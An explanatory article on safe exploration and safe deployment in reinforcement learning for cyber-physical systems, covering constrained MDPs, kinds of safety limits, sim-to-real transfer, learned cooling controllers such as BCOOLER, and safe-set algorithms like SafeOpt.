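# Safe exploration and safe deployment in reinforcement learning for cyber-physical systems

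## Safety during learning and safety of the finished policy

Safe exploration and safe deployment are two safety aims for controllers trained by reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a computer improves its behaviour by trial and error. Safe exploration means avoiding failures on the system while the controller is still learning. Safe deployment means showing that the finished controller meets its specification before it runs the real system. The specification lists the requirements on the controller's behaviour, such as never exceeding a certain speed or temperature. The difference between the two aims matters most for cyber-physical systems such as chiller plants, drones and satellites, in which software controls a physical process through sensors and actuators. Unlike a bad move in a board game, a bad action by one of these systems can wreck the machine or injure people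 nearby.

### How a controller learns

Suppose a small drone has to cross a warehouse and land on a pad. Ten times a second, its software reads the drone's position, speed and tilt and sets the speed of its four rotors. The policy is the rule that turns those readings into rotor commands, and it is now often a neural network with many adjustable weights. The weights start out more or less random, so the drone lurches about at first. After each step, the software computes a reward, a number that engineers design to be higher the closer the drone gets to the pad. The learning algorithm repeatedly runs the policy and adjusts the weights to make commands that led to high reward more likely, sometimes for millions of steps.

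During learning, the algorithm must try commands that do not yet look good, since otherwise it would never find better ones. This is called exploration, and it creates physical risk. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a learner exploring at random has to visit a bad state before it can label that state as bad. Their example is a helicopter learning to hover, where occasional random commands can cause repeated crashes.

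The usual mathematical description of all this is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states (where the drone is and how it is moving), a set of actions (the rotor commands), a probability distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state once the present state and action are known. "Markov" refers to that last part: the next state depends on the present state and action, with no further dependence on the history. The aim is to find the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward,

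$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, the discount factor $\gamma$ (just below 1) makes later rewards count for less, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over everything left to chance, such as draughts and starting positions.

That formula does not account for safety. Many engineers subtract a penalty for every crash, but the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives three reasons why this falls short: a violation may be rare but catastrophic, it may be unacceptable even during training, and it may not translate into a smooth penalty. The size of the penalty is also hard to choose. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) observe in *SB-TRPO* that small penalties tend to produce unsafe policies, while large ones tend to produce overly cautious policies that fail at the task.

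The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps the two accounts apart. Each step now carries a cost $c_t$ as well as a reward, a number charged for unsafe behaviour, and the expected total cost has to stay below a limit $d$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,c_t\Big]\le d.$$

For the drone, the cost could be 1 for every step it spends within half a metre of a shelf and 0 otherwise. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) uses several costs in the model, each with its own limit, which would let the engineers cap time near shelves and motor overheating separately.

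### Harm before and after the end of training

The CMDP does not specify which policies must respect the limit. Training produces a series of policies, $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots, \pi_K$, each a revision of the one before, and the limit could apply to all of them or only to the last.

For a long time researchers used "safe reinforcement learning" for both safety during learning and safety of the finished policy. García and Fernández defined it as learning in which safety matters "during the learning and/or deployment processes", which covered two different lines of research. One group of methods changed the quantity that the algorithm maximises. García and Fernández found that most researchers in this group wanted a safe policy at the end and had little interest in safe exploration. The other group changed the way the algorithm explores. A helicopter-control competition in 2009 had ranked its entries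 on performance after learning, and García and Fernández remarked that reducing crashes during learning as well would be of particular interest for real robots, where learning happens on the machine itself and not in a simulator.

Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2020), in *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*, found that most methods still made the trained agent less likely to violate constraints without making its training safe. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, called for safety during learning, because broken hardware is expensive, and for safety of the optimised policy, because systems that work around people need certification.

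*Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) formally distinguishes "safe deployment" from "safe exploration" by the policies to which the cost limit applies. In safe deployment it applies only to the optimised policy, while in safe exploration it applies to every policy from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_K$.

*SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026), a paper on producing policies with statistical guarantees in simulation, keeps both terms but requires more of safe deployment, which it defines as ensuring, before execution, that the final policy adheres to its specification. A policy can meet the definition of Xu and colleagues without anybody knowing it, whereas the later definition requires somebody to establish beforehand that the policy is safe. An engineer deciding whether to switch a controller on can use only the later definition.

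A hypothetical example shows how much safety during learning can differ from safety of the finished policy. Two teams each train a drone over 2,000 flights. Team A's drone crashes 40 times, all early in training, and its finished policy never crashes. Team B's drone never crashes during training, but its finished policy crashes in 1% of scenarios. A scenario is a starting state together with a sequence of disturbances, which here means a take-off point plus the draughts and forklift traffic during the flight. Over 10,000 flights in service, Team B can expect about 100 crashes, while Team A's total stays at 40.

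Team A's case is easy to accept, because a policy that ends up safe may have been unsafe early in training. Team B's is more puzzling, because the formula of Xu and colleagues seems to rule it out. If the limit applies to every policy in the series, and the finished policy is the last of them, then the finished policy should be safe too.

A crash-free training record gives weaker assurance than a safety limit that holds. Suppose the final version of Team B's policy flew only the last 50 training flights. At a crash rate of 1%, the chance of completing all 50 without a crash is $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%, so the clean finish is unsurprising. But if all 2,000 flights had carried a 1% risk, the chance of no crashes would have been about two in a billion, so luck cannot explain the whole record. Either the earlier policies were more cautious than the final one, or training conditions were safer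 than those in service. Perhaps Team B flew at night with the warehouse doors shut, or had a human pilot take over whenever a shelf came too close. In that case, the clean record depended on the quiet conditions or the pilot, and the policy will have neither in service.

Safety during learning can conflict with the safety of the finished policy. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists three separate goals with a trade-off between them: a final policy that meets its safety threshold, a high reward, and few violations in training. Reducing violations in training requires more cautious exploration. Some actions look dangerous only because the learner knows little about them, so a cautious learner may avoid them and never discover a faster or safer route.

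Hasanbeig and colleagues describe the same tension in trainee helicopter pilots, who repeatedly lift off slightly and set down at once, always keeping a safe landing within reach. At first, trainees cannot safely attempt the manoeuvres of a fully trained pilot. A learner that never leaves its safe region may also never learn how to respond when a gust pushes it out.

Experiments show that an algorithm can exceed a safety limit during learning and still arrive at a policy that satisfies it. *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (2024) compared three algorithms on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with obstacles, with a cost limit of 25 per episode and 5 million training steps. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a standard algorithm for CMDPs, and a second algorithm, LAMBDA, each took roughly 1.5 million steps to satisfy the limit, close to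 a third of the training run. The third, CERL, stayed within the limit throughout training.

A results table that listed only the finished policies would hide this difference. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) argues that benchmark metrics either ignore safety during training or give only a general impression of it. It proposes measuring the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps, which distinguishes brief contact with a shelf from a long scrape along it.

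Curcio and colleagues call algorithms such as CPO effective for safe exploration, though not built to reach zero violations. Given these results, "effective" seems too strong for a method that spent 1.5 million steps over the limit. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) say more directly in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that methods of this family generally do not guarantee that the constraint holds throughout learning.

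### Three kinds of limit

So far, "within the limit" has meant within the CMDP's limit on expected cost. Engineers also use limits on the probability of failure and limits that must hold at every step, and a policy can satisfy one kind while badly violating another. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven formulations, including these three.

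In a hypothetical example, a drone flight lasts 1,000 steps and, ignoring discounting for now, incurs a cost of 1 for each step inside the half-metre margin around a shelf. A "grazing" policy cuts a corner on every flight and spends exactly 24 steps inside the margin. A "sticking" policy stays outside the margin on 99 flights out of 100, but on the other one it jams against a shelf for 500 steps.

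| Limit | Formula | Grazing policy | Sticking policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at most 25 | $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t c_t]\le 25$ | Met (24) | Met (5) |
| Probability of any unsafe step at most 1% | $\mathbb{P}(c_t>0\text{ for some }t)\le 0.01$ | Broken (100%) | Met (1%) |
| No unsafe step at any time | $\mathbb{P}(c_t=0)=1$ for every $t$ | Broken | Broken |

Both policies pass the first test, and the one that jams against the shelf scores better on it. The grazing policy enters the forbidden margin on every flight and still satisfies the CMDP. Wagner and colleagues give 25 as a typical limit in Safety Gymnasium, a widely used suite of test tasks. They accept such limits for things like battery drain and wear, where some cost is tolerable as long as it stays low on average. Where any cost means a collision with a person, a positive limit permits the collisions it was meant to prevent.

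There is a bridge between the first two kinds of limit. Wachi and colleagues cite the inequality

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{at least one unsafe step})\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}].$$

An engineer who wants at most a 1% chance of failure can therefore guarantee it by setting the expected-cost limit at 0.01. A limit of 25 guarantees only that the probability is at most 25, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. The 0.01 limit is also stricter than necessary. The sticking policy's failure probability is exactly the permitted 1%, but its expected cost of 5 is far above the limit. This is why Mestres and colleagues stress that the two formulations are not equivalent, even though a suitable choice of cost lets one imply the other.

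When the cost limit is zero, the differences disappear. Costs cannot be negative, so an average cost of zero means that unsafe steps have probability zero. Wagner and colleagues base their method on this fact.

Most CMDPs discount costs as well as rewards, which gives late failures little weight. With $\gamma=0.99$, an unsafe step at step 500 counts less than a hundredth as much as one at take-off. A probability limit must also specify whether it applies to each time step or to the whole flight. Brunke and colleagues rank safety guarantees on three levels: constraints that always hold at the top, constraints that hold with a stated probability in the middle, and constraints that training only encourages at the bottom, where they also place limits on expected cost. Their middle level applies to each time step separately, whereas the probability limit in the table applies to the whole flight.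 If the steps were independent, a guarantee of 99.9% per step would leave only about a 37% chance of completing a 1,000-step flight without a violation.

The kind of safety limit and when it applies are separate choices, and a safety claim has to specify both. In practice, the strictest limits are often used when learning takes place on the real system. Wachi and colleagues found limits that must hold at every step in work on safe exploration for planetary rovers and medical treatment, where a single mistake during learning may be unacceptable.

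### Where the training happens

Whether a failure in training hurts anyone depends on where the training takes place, and there are three main possibilities.

In online learning, the policy learns on the real system from data that it generates itself, so there is physical risk from the first training step. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that as long as the system's dynamics are uncertain, the consequences of any action are also uncertain, and every interaction is to some degree an experiment that may end in catastrophe.

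In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), a strong image-based algorithm learned directly in a driving task where grass counted as unsafe ground and the task environment stood in for the real world. The algorithm spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass before it reached its best performance. Its finished policy still drove onto the grass at times because it had been trained to maximise return rather than to minimise violations.

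In simulation-based training, the policy learns in a computer model of the system, so crashes cause no physical damage. The same driving study tested methods that trained entirely inside a learned simulator, and these entered no unsafe states in the task environment during training. Physical risk begins when the finished policy takes control of the real machine. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) warns that a policy that satisfies its safety constraint in simulation can violate it in production, and that this is most dangerous where the policy must be safe from its first contact with the real system.

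That danger comes from the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how the simulator and the real system respond to the same actions. *Enabling Safety-Critical Wireless Communications via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two examples for drones: aerodynamic drag and temporary radio interference. A simulator may leave out these effects, which can lead a trained policy into unsafe actions. The paper addresses this with a safety filter, a component that checks each proposed action and replaces unsafe ones, in this case with a command to hover and stop transmitting.

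Another common answer is domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's parameters during training so that the policy works across a range of systems. Curcio and colleagues cite 2018 work by Peng and colleagues that randomised the dynamics of a simulated robot. Xu and colleagues describe similar tests that vary a simulated robot's mass, ground friction and joint damping. For the warehouse drone, each training flight might use a new payload weight, motor strength and pattern of draughts, so that the policy can't depend on one exact value of any of them. But randomisation can vary only what the simulator models. If the simulator leaves out drag, the drone first flies with drag in the warehouse.

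Offline learning uses only logged data from the real system, with no new trials. Nothing moves while the policy learns, so the first physical risk again comes when the finished policy first acts. (Whoever produced the log, whether a human pilot or an older controller, had already taken whatever risk the recorded flights involved.)

García and Fernández discuss a closely related approach, in which the learner works from a fixed set of a teacher's demonstrations. They call it safe because it is off-line, but they note that the quality of the demonstrations limits the learner and that it is unclear what the learner should do in a state that no demonstration covers. The second weakness is serious for safety because skilled pilots seldom come close to crashing. Their logs therefore contain few examples of how to recover from a near-crash, and the policy is likely to be weakest in those situations.

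### Does the way of training decide which aim comes first?

Curcio and colleagues conclude from the contrast between the real system and the simulator that the learning paradigm determines which of the two aims matters most. Online learning requires rigorous safe exploration. Simulation-based learning avoids the physical risk by confining the hazards of training to a virtual environment, but the finished policy must then be shown to be safe.

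The two drone teams show why this is plausible. If Team A's 40 crashes happened in a simulator, they used a little computing time, and Team A has the better controller. If they happened in a warehouse, they wrecked 40 drones and perhaps injured a worker, and the project may well have ended before the good policy appeared. Team B's spotless training record has little value unless the drone was real.

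Some researchers already work as though the claim were settled. Wagner and colleagues leave safe exploration out of their scope because they assume that training takes place in simulation or in a controlled environment that contains the effects of any violations.

Still, Curcio and colleagues make this claim in a review of earlier work without testing it, and their own experiments use only simulators. They do not mention offline learning here, although by the same reasoning it belongs with simulation. Even if safety during learning is paramount, it does not guarantee that the finished policy is safe. Team B could have trained on a real drone with perfect safety and would still have faced about 100 crashes in service.

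Many projects also combine ways of training. Curcio and colleagues want to study whether policies from their method can keep learning on physical hardware, which would bring back the exploration risks that the simulator had removed. An operator who keeps replacing the running policy with newer ones from a simulator also faces a recurring risk, because each new policy is controlling the physical system for the first time.

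If the claim holds, engineers who train a controller on a live plant will face their hardest safety problem during learning, whereas a controller trained in a simulator will need protection mainly after training. Cooling plants and a race car test the first part of the claim, while simulated robots, aircraft collision avoidance and a satellite bear on the second. The important details in each case are what the engineers could guarantee and on what assumptions.

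## Cooling plants whose controller learned while running them

DeepMind, Google and Trane Technologies, a supplier of building-management systems, let a reinforcement-learning controller run the cooling plants of two occupied sites while it was still learning. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru et al., 2022) describes the trials. One plant cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other cooled a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The engineers had no simulator accurate enough to train in, so the controller had to learn from the plants.

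The controller's predecessor ran in Google's own data centres. In 2016 it only recommended settings to human operators, who found the advice useful but laborious to carry out. Gamble and Gao (2018) report in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the software was setting the equipment directly by 2018. Its energy savings grew from 12% to about 30% over nine months as data accumulated, even though the engineers had confined it to a narrow operating range for safety. Commercial buildings were harder to control because demand for cooling varies with the number of people inside, and because the new controller had to coordinate more equipment within many more limits.

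### The plant and its limits

In a large building, pumped water carries heat from the rooms to a chiller plant. There, a chiller (in effect a very large refrigerator) moves the heat into a second loop of water, called condenser water. The condenser water flows to cooling towers outside, which remove the heat by evaporation. Running the towers harder uses more electricity, but it makes the condenser water colder, so the chillers use less.

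Normally, a set of hand-written rules called the Sequence of Operations determines which machines run and gives each one a setpoint, the target value for the machine's own controller. The learned controller, BCOOLER, took over most of those decisions. Every five minutes it read 50 measurements, selected by engineers from 176, and chose an action with 12 components. These included a water temperature for each of three chillers (between 40 and 52°F, or about 4 to 11°C), the flow of condenser water and the number of pumps running. The reward was the negative of the energy the plant used in those five minutes.

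BCOOLER also had to respect 59 constraints on its actions, such as a cap on a chiller's setpoint, and 24 constraints on observations, such as the highest permitted reading on a water-temperature sensor. In symbols, the problem was

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad x\le a_t\le y,\qquad c(s_t,\dots,s_{t+h})\le u,$$

where $x$ and $y$ bound the action $a_t$, $c$ picks out something like the highest reading of one sensor over the next $h$ steps, and $u$ is the limit on that reading. A CMDP's cost limit applies to an expected total, so a cool morning can make up for a hot afternoon. Here it cannot.

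Luo and colleagues could guarantee the limits on actions because the software chooses the action itself. If a setpoint may not exceed 42°F, the software never sends a higher one. A sensor reading fifteen minutes later depends not only on the action but also on the weather, how many people are in the building and the settings of the past hour. On a very hot afternoon, perhaps no permitted action would keep the reading within its limit. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, find the same difficulty in electricity grids. Restricting a generator's output is straightforward, but the grid's nonlinear behaviour makes it hard to find outputs that keep voltages and line flows safe.

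A guaranteed limit on actions rules out the settings the engineers listed as forbidden, but a combination of permitted settings could still leave the clinic too warm.

### How BCOOLER chose an action

BCOOLER used ten neural networks with the same structure. Each took the 50 measurements and a candidate action as input and made 25 predictions: the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes, and the highest or lowest value that each of the 24 constrained readings would reach in that time. The networks started from different random weights and received the training data in different orders. For each quantity, the average of the ten predictions, $\mu$, served as the final prediction. The ten predictions tended to be closer together in familiar situations than in unfamiliar ones, so their standard deviation, $\sigma$, served as a measure of uncertainty.

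At each five-minute step, the algorithm did the following:

1. It sampled about 100,000 candidate actions that satisfied the action constraints, most of them close to the current settings.
2. It predicted the power use and the constrained readings for every candidate.
3. It discarded every candidate with $\mu_c+\alpha\sigma_c>u$ for any constrained reading, where $\alpha=1$. In other words, the prediction plus one standard deviation had to stay within the limit.
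4. In 95% of steps it exploited what it had learned, choosing the remaining candidate with the lowest $\mu_E+\alpha\sigma_E$, where $E$ stands for energy use. Uncertainty counted against a candidate.
5. In the other 5% it explored, drawing a remaining candidate at random with probability proportional to $\exp[\beta(-\mu_E+\alpha\sigma_E)]$, where $\beta=0.01$. Uncertainty now counted in a candidate's favour, because trying it would teach the networks more.

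If no candidate survived step 3, BCOOLER handed control back to the Sequence of Operations.

Suppose there are only four candidates and one constrained reading, the temperature of the water going to the building, which must stay at or below 45°F. All the numbers are invented.

| Candidate | Predicted peak temperature (°F) | Peak plus margin (°F) | Predicted power (kW) | Power plus uncertainty (kW) | Power minus uncertainty (kW) |
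|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.0 ± 0.3 | 44.3 | 410 ± 10 | 420 | 400 |
| B | 44.6 ± 0.2 | 44.8 | 395 ± 8 | 403 | 387 |
| C | 44.7 ± 0.6 | 45.3 (discarded) | 370 ± 15 | – | – |
| D | 44.2 ± 0.5 | 44.7 | 400 ± 30 | 430 | 370 |

Candidate C has the lowest predicted power, and its predicted temperature is within the limit. But the networks' predictions of that temperature vary enough to push the total to 45.3°F, so the algorithm discards C. In an ordinary step, it then picks B, which has the lowest power after a penalty for uncertainty is added. In an exploratory step, D is the most likely choice, at about 39%, because it might use as little as 370 kW. BCOOLER therefore explored uncertain ways of saving energy only among actions that had passed the check on the limits.

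One standard deviation is a thin margin, because an action that only just passed the check would still break the limit about 16% of the time if prediction errors were normally distributed and the networks' disagreement measured them correctly. The networks could also agree on a wrong prediction, for instance after a sensor had drifted. Luo and colleagues claim only that the observation constraints hold if the prediction model is correct.

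BCOOLER sometimes exploited sensor drift. In one case, a chiller's own thermometer read 2°F higher than the main supply sensor, and BCOOLER learned that it could set this chiller to 47°F and still deliver water at the permitted 45°F. It would not have learned this in a simulator that assumed accurate thermometers. However, the correction works only while the fault stays the same. If a technician recalibrated the chiller's thermometer, the 47°F setting would deliver water 2°F over the limit until the networks learned about the change.

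### A new policy every day

The team retrained BCOOLER's networks daily on the data gathered so far. Since the networks determine which actions are ruled out and which of the rest is chosen, every retraining produced a new policy. Luo and colleagues call this a form of policy iteration, and BCOOLER did it directly on the real plant. Policy iteration repeatedly estimates how well the current policy performs and uses the estimate to improve it.

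Each trial lasted three months, and BCOOLER ran the plant on alternate days, so each site would have used roughly 45 successive policies. Each policy was both a stage in learning and a new deployment, which made safe exploration and safe deployment parts of the same daily cycle.

Before a new policy took over, the engineers evaluated it mainly by testing the networks' predictions. They collected a few dozen expected relationships from experts and past data, changed one setting at a time in the network's input, and checked whether the prediction moved as expected. For example, running two chillers uses more energy than running one at a low cooling load of about 200 tons (a ton of cooling is roughly 3.5 kW), but less at 800 tons. The average score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. The tests gave useful evidence that the networks had learned what the settings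 do, but they did not show that the resulting policy would respect its 24 observation limits, let alone prove that every policy would do so throughout learning.

The tests exposed a problem with the historical data. Many settings had hardly ever changed under the Sequence of Operations, so a network could predict energy use well from weather and load alone. Such a network was useless for choosing between actions. Selecting the inputs more carefully helped, but the networks still failed to learn some relationships, such as the effect of the number of condenser pumps on energy use. In the end the team trained only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, although it had about ten times as much from the Sequence of Operations. BCOOLER had to experiment on the plant to get data with enough variety.

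For the people in the building, BCOOLER was learning online, with a daily update. Each retraining used a stored log, but BCOOLER had produced that log itself, partly by exploring deliberately at 5% of the day's 288 steps, or about 14 times a day. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) instead describes it as trained offline, on the grounds that exploring a live building is expensive and unsafe.

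### Energy savings and broken limits

To compare the two controllers, the team alternated them daily. It discarded the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than Trane's Sequence of Operations at one site and 13% less at the other. The Sequence of Operations had been tuned before the trials, so the savings compared with an ordinary plant might have been larger. Savings were greater in cool weather and at low loads. On hot days with high loads, the machines were already running near full capacity, which left less to optimise.

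The safety results are less exact. Luo and colleagues show that at one site BCOOLER satisfied the observation constraints most of the time, about as often as the Sequence of Operations did. Both controllers broke some of the limits. In some cases the limits were too tight, and the engineers worked with Trane to correct them. That was reasonable, since the facility managers had never had to write their requirements as inequalities before. But some of the compliance may therefore have come from changing the limits rather than from better control.

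To protect the chillers, one constraint allowed them to switch on or off no more than once every two hours. The networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so they could easily turn off a chiller that the building would need an hour later. The engineers therefore wrote their own rules for the number of chillers and left the remaining settings to the learned model. They also had to find and remove contradictions between constraints, which had sometimes left BCOOLER with no permitted action.

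Several safeguards lay outside the learned controller. The building-management system ran its own safety checks and could change an action before passing it to the equipment. BCOOLER could take control only after an operator flipped a switch. Control returned automatically to the Sequence of Operations if BCOOLER broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount or failed to produce an action. Either company could also switch BCOOLER off by hand, and only Trane could then switch it back on.

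The trial results therefore reflect the combination of the learned policy, the engineers' rules, the building system's checks and the old controller kept as a backup. Luo and colleagues could not measure how much each part contributed because the trials were too short to run the system without each one. Rawat also cautions that the evidence comes from two field experiments rather than a broad, long-term rollout.

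### Why small violations were acceptable

Luo and colleagues chose a method that would satisfy the observation constraints if its predictions were right, and accepted a small amount of violation when they were wrong. They had considered two stricter methods. One was to penalize each violation, but they found it very hard to get specific penalty values. The other was to require that the constraints always hold, but no controller could guarantee that for future readings.

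The engineers could accept some violations because they did little harm. If the supply water is half a degree too warm for ten minutes, some rooms may become slightly less comfortable, and the next action can correct the error. The plants had also broken these limits from time to time under the old rules, so people in the buildings were already living with such lapses. Where the engineers could not accept any violation, they wrote the requirement as a limit on actions, which the software could enforce with certainty.

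Su and colleagues found that safe reinforcement learning rarely involves training on a real system, and that the exceptions are mostly low-risk, such as building energy management. Power grid researchers mainly train in simulation because a mistake on a real grid could be far more serious.

The trials only partly support the claim by Curcio and colleagues that online learning requires rigorous safe exploration. Much of the engineering went into safety during learning, but the exploration was not especially rigorous, since it relied on a small margin around predictions that could be wrong. This was good enough for a plant where errors were small, brief and reversible. The same algorithm would be a poor choice for a drone flying near people, because a violation could be a collision, and handing back control afterward would not undo the harm.

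### Training from logs or in a simulator

Data-centre operators have less room for error. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) write that production data centres tolerate no safety violations and that training on the live system is nearly impossible. The second claim seems overstated, because Google's controller improved for months while running real data centres. But the worry is understandable, since Meta (2022) warned that a single miscalculation in an experiment on a live data centre could cause a loss of power.

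Zhan and colleagues also doubted that a simulator could capture how heat moves through a server room accurately enough, so they trained a policy on 15 to 20 months of records from two rooms in a large commercial data centre in China. The policy controlled the fan speeds and water valves of the rooms' air-cooling units. Because the conventional controllers had produced a narrow range of data, the training method penalised actions that strayed far from the recorded ones. To get more from limited data, it also used a physical regularity, requiring the learned model of the room to be consistent whether it ran forwards or backwards in time. The reward penalised high temperatures.

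The data-centre operator handed over control gradually, first letting the policy run four cooling units in a room, then six, and eventually all ten or eleven. Over 2,000 hours in total, the policy cut cooling energy by 14–21% and broke no safety or operational limit.

This is a better safety record than BCOOLER's, but 2,000 hours is a limited test. Even if every hour had been an independent trial of the same policy, running that long without a violation would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as one violation in about 670 hours. The team also compared methods on a small test facility with 22 servers, where overheating would do less harm. There, some of the other learned controllers let the cold aisle (the space from which servers draw cool air) exceed its temperature limit. One of these had also learned offline, which avoided harm during training but did not make the finished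 policy safe.

Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a policy trained in a physics-based model of the company's buildings, including their geometry, materials and cooling equipment. Starting from real historical conditions, Meta tried different actions in the simulator and used the best results to update the policy. The simulator could also produce conditions missing from the historical records, which a few months on a live plant could not do. In a pilot that began in 2021, the policy directly set the airflow into one group of data centres. It cut the energy used by the supply fans by 20% and water use by 4% on average, and Meta reports that temperatures stayed within specification. The policy's job was much narrower than BCOOLER's, with one airflow setpoint instead of 12 components, which probably made the move to real buildings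 easier.

Simulator results do not always predict performance in a real building. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes a heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) controller that Silvestri and colleagues trained in a simplified thermal model calibrated with measurements. In simulation, it used 29% more energy than an ideal controller that planned ahead with a model of the building. In the real building, over a two-month cooling season, it improved temperature control by 68% over the best rule-based controller without using more energy. Because the two comparisons have different baselines, an operator could not have used the simulated figure to predict the effect of replacing the existing rules.

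For these controllers, the main safety question had become whether a policy with no experience of running the equipment would work when it took over. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) proposes testing several candidate policies in a digital twin, a computer model of a particular facility, before any of them runs the real equipment. It also proposes a safety filter that replaces each unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Any sim-to-real gap between the twin and the data centre weakens the evidence from these tests. Zhan and colleagues and Meta got their most direct evidence by letting the policy run real equipment, but the definition of safe deployment requires evidence before that point.

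Most research has not reached that stage. In *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026) examined the abstracts of 28 data-centre control studies and found that 18 went no further than simulation, while five reached physical hardware or a working facility.

The hotel system in *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) has moved between these approaches. Its first version learned in a simulator built from the hotel's records. In those records, open cooling valves coincided with hot rooms because the old controller opened the valves when rooms became hot. The simulator sometimes reproduced this pattern instead of the valves' cooling effect, much as BCOOLER's early networks had failed to learn what their actions did. The second version has no simulator and retrains every night on the recorded data. A penalty keeps each new policy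 close to the previous one, and a rule that training cannot alter limits each valve to a change of 10 percentage points every five minutes.

Both versions have so far run only in shadow mode, in which the system logs the learned controller's commands without carrying them out. The old controller still generates all the data, so the nightly training is offline learning. It will become online learning once the hotel lets the new controller move the valves. The planned rules for that step are lenient, which makes sense only where a violation means no more than an uncomfortable room. A unit can switch to the learned controller if its predicted violation rate is below 40%, and it switches back automatically if the measured rate reaches 60%.

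## A race car that learned on the track with a simulator-trained fallback

Safe exploration requires some prior knowledge, because a learner that knows nothing about a system cannot tell a harmless untried action from a disastrous one. BCOOLER started with engineers' limits on every setting, hand-written rules that could take over, and a plant where most mistakes were mild. A car learning to drive fast around obstacles has less room for error, because one badly timed burst of throttle can cause a crash.

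Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, call safe exploration "hopeless" without assumptions, because the learner would have no known safe place to start. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, add that if a system can change abruptly, a slight change in the policy may produce drastically different behaviour, so past experience is no guide to the next trial. Prior knowledge therefore usually consists of a safe place to begin and a limit on how sharply the system's behaviour can change between tried and untried actions.

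### Keeping a way back

Most exploration algorithms assume that the learner can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) point out that this is seldom true of physical systems. A crashed helicopter cannot fly home, and a skier in a valley without a lift is stuck there. They call an exploration policy safe at level $\delta$ if, whenever someone recalls the machine, some return policy would bring it home with probability at least $\delta$. Deciding whether such an exploration policy exists is NP-hard in general, so their algorithm enforces a stricter condition that is easier to compute.

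A way back is useful only if the learner can find it. Suppose a rover can enter a canyon with one exit, which is equally likely to be at the north or the south end. Driving to the wrong end sends the rover over a cliff. A safe way home always exists, but any plan made in advance has only a 50% chance of finding it.

Moldovan and Abbeel tested their method on a simulated 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, and height measurements from orbit gave it a rough map. An explorer that ignored safety soon got stuck in a crater and could learn nothing more. At a safety level of 98%, the rover reduced the uncertainty in its map more than twice as much as that explorer did, and at 70%, about eleven times as much.

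### Growing a safe set

SafeOpt, the algorithm of Sui and colleagues, starts with at least one setting known to be safe and gradually adds others. It models the unknown safety score with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction a margin of error, wide where data are scarce and narrow where they are plentiful. The algorithm adds an untried setting $x'$ to the safe set if, for some setting $x$ already in it,

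$$\ell(x)-L\,d(x,x')\ge h,$$

where $\ell(x)$ is a cautious lower estimate of the score at $x$, $d(x,x')$ is the distance between the two settings, $L$ is the fastest rate at which the score can change, and $h$ is the lowest acceptable score.

Suppose engineers are tuning the speed at which a car passes a cone, and the gap between them must be at least 10 cm. Tests at 2 m/s show a gap of at least 36 cm. If the gap cannot shrink by more than 20 cm for each extra metre per second, speeds up to 3.3 m/s are safe, because $36-20\times1.3=10$. The algorithm can now try 3.3 m/s. If the gap at that speed is at least 22 cm, the safe set grows to include speeds up to 3.9 m/s.

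The safety of each trial depends on the figure of 20 cm. If the car starts to skid at 3 m/s, the gap may shrink much faster, and the car could hit the cone in the trial at 3.3 m/s. SafeOpt also cannot jump across a dangerous range, so if speeds between 4 and 5 m/s were unsafe but 6 m/s was safe, it would never try 6 m/s.

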